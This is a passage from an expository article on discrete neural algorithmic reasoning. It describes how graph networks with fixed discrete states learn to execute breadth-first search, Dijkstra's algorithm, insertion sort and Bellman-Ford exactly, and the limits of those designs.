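*Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, also by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, removes the graded values. After every step, each node and each edge must be in one of a fixed number of states. For breadth-first search, Yandex Research lists two node states, "discovered" and "not discovered", and two edge states, which record whether the edge points to a parent. The network uses hard attention, so in each attention head a node receives a message from exactly one neighbour instead of a weighted mixture.

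Distances and edge weights don't fit into a short list of states, so the network stores them separately. They can influence only which neighbour a node attends to, through a mark on the edge with the smallest or largest value. The network never learns to add. It learns only when to apply fixed operations, which use switches that are either 0 or 1:

$$s_i^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{inc}(x_i^{(t)}) + \mathrm{keep}(x_i^{(t)})\, s_i^{(t)} + \sum_j \mathrm{push}(e_{ji}^{(t)})\, s_{ji}^{(t)}$$

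$$s_{ij}^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{inc}(e_{ij}^{(t)}) + \mathrm{keep}(e_{ij}^{(t)})\, s_{ij}^{(t)} + \mathrm{push}(x_i^{(t)})\, s_i^{(t)}$$

Here $s_i$ and $s_{ij}$ are the numbers stored at node *i* and at the edge from *i* to *j*, and $x_i$ and $e_{ij}$ are the discrete states of that node and edge. In the four-node example, Dijkstra's algorithm computes b's distance through a. Node a pushes its distance of 1 onto the edge a–b, which keeps its weight of 2, adds the 1, and then pushes the total of 3 to b. The sum is exact, so no approximation error can grow over a long run.

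With supervision on every transition, the discrete networks solved every graph completely on all six SALSA-CLRS tasks, on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes, although no training graph had more than 16. A pointer graph network completely solved none of the 1,600-node graphs on breadth-first search. A single discrete network trained on all six tasks together also had perfect scores. Without the restriction to discrete states, the same processor did no better than the baselines.

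The stronger evidence comes from checking the rule itself instead of sampling its results. A node's next state depends only on its current state and the one message it receives. Breadth-first search has two node states, so the node update has four cases, leaving aside an extra node that communicates with all the others. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked the possible transitions of their trained networks, and also that the attention always prefers the marked edge among edges whose states are equally suitable. If all these checks succeed, the network follows the algorithm on graphs of any size. A slow drift like the one behind the floods can't build up, because all undiscovered nodes have exactly the same state.

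Training doesn't guarantee a correct network, but the check can show afterwards whether it produced one. The researchers still used the length of the true trace to set how many steps each network ran.

Grötschla, Mathys and colleagues (2024) presented a related design in *GraphFSA*, which learns a finite state automaton that runs on every node. They tested it on cellular automata, grids of cells that all follow the same local rule.

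### Insertion sort with six states

Mylonas and Spyropoulos found that the usual reasoner could sort many lists long before insertion sort would have finished. They then built a discrete network, described in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, that has to go through the algorithm's steps. The elements form a chain in which only neighbours exchange messages. Each position holds a number and one of six states, which record its role in the algorithm. Three of the states mark *j*, where the current insertion began, *k*, which holds the element moving left, and *i*, the position just before *k*. The other three mark the position that will become *j* next, a position where *j* and *k* coincide, and a position with no role.

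The network reproduces the backward moves that the CLRS trace leaves out. Inserting the 3 into the partly sorted list 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 takes three steps:

| List | *i* | *k* | *j* | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 | position 3 | position 4 | position 4 | 5 > 3 | swap |
| 2, 4, 3, 5, 1 | position 2 | position 3 | position 4 | 4 > 3 | swap |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | position 1 | position 2 | position 4 | 2 < 3 | insertion finished |

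The fifth position now has to become the new *j*. The comparison that ended the insertion took place at the other end of the list, and messages move only one position per step. Mylonas and Spyropoulos therefore added a virtual node, which reads all the edges and sends a summary to every position.

After training on lists of 16 elements, the network sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 elements and got every position's state right. A random list of 16 needs about 60 swaps on average and a list of 128 about 4,060, so sorting the longer lists requires long runs without a harmful error.

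The result also depended on supervising the virtual node at each step on whether the current insertion had finished. Without this supervision, the network sorted no lists, even at length 16, although the training loss already covered every state and every number and the virtual node had access to all the information it needed. This score counts only fully sorted lists, so it doesn't show how close the network came. A network that always missed the end of an insertion would fail on nearly every list even if its other transitions were perfect.

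### Exact learning from local instructions

In *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (January 2026), Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues proved that training finds an exact rule for a special type of graph network. Good results on sampled graphs can't prove this. Their theorems cover training as well, unlike the earlier theorem of Nerem and colleagues on Bellman-Ford.

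Each node holds a vector of bits, with one part for its own variables and another for messages. The training set consists of single instructions, not graphs. Each instruction specifies what a node should write when a certain block of its bits has a certain pattern. Many separately initialised networks learn these instructions, and the graph network uses their average as the update rule for every node. Before the nodes exchange messages, the graph network rounds the result to zeros and ones, which removes small errors before they can add up.

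The resulting network executes breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman-Ford without error, with arbitrarily high probability. A more general theorem covers every algorithm in which nodes compute locally and exchange messages with their neighbours in rounds, as long as memory and messages have a fixed maximum size. For Bellman-Ford, the number of training instructions grows as $l D^2$, where *l* is the number of bits per variable and *D* is the largest number of neighbours a node can have. The network works on graphs of up to $2^l - 1$ nodes.

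The proofs assume infinitely wide networks, and their guarantees may hold only for very large ensembles. The researchers calculate that even message flooding, in which nodes only pass a message on, can require thousands of networks when *l* or *D* is below 10. They therefore ran the learning experiments only on flooding, mostly on trees of seven nodes. For the other algorithms, they checked the instructions but did not train the networks.

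The theorems cover depth-first search, on which ordinary reasoners long did badly, so the algorithm's sequential nature doesn't rule out learning it exactly. But the training set in effect contains the program, and the network learns to apply it without error. Each step of the algorithm also takes many rounds, because the network works through it bit by bit.

### The price, and discrete states without hints

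These designs make the state easy to interpret because the designer has already done much of the interpretation. For Discrete Neural Insertion Sort, Mylonas and Spyropoulos supplied the chain, the six states, the outcome of every comparison, the correct transitions and the signal that an insertion has finished. The network had to learn only how the roles and numbers move in a limited number of situations, so it closely resembles a compiled network. Its success shows that training can find an exact rule when there are few enough options, but provides little evidence about what an unrestricted reasoner does.

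Restricting the states also limits which algorithms a network can express. With hard attention, a node cannot average its neighbours' values in one step, so some CLRS transitions would take several steps.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tried to partly avoid this drawback by training discrete networks for breadth-first search without hints. They chose only the number of states, *k*, and let training determine what the states meant. They then inspected how the best networks used them. Their inspection comes closer than any other published work to testing whether a reasoner develops intermediate values without being trained to predict them.

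The networks mostly used the states to record a node's distance from the source. Most of the parents they predicted correctly were in the first *k* layers, and beyond distance *k* the states no longer followed the search. A probe for distance would therefore have succeeded on shallow graphs, even though the networks had no rule for deeper ones. The distances are also weak evidence that the networks used breadth-first search in particular. A node's parent is always one layer closer to the source, so any method of finding it needs some information about the layers.

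The algorithm needs only two node states, because the step at which a node changes state gives the node's distance. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova argue that with so few states, a network that is perfect on sufficiently varied validation graphs must be correct on graphs of any size. None of their hint-free networks reached a perfect validation score.
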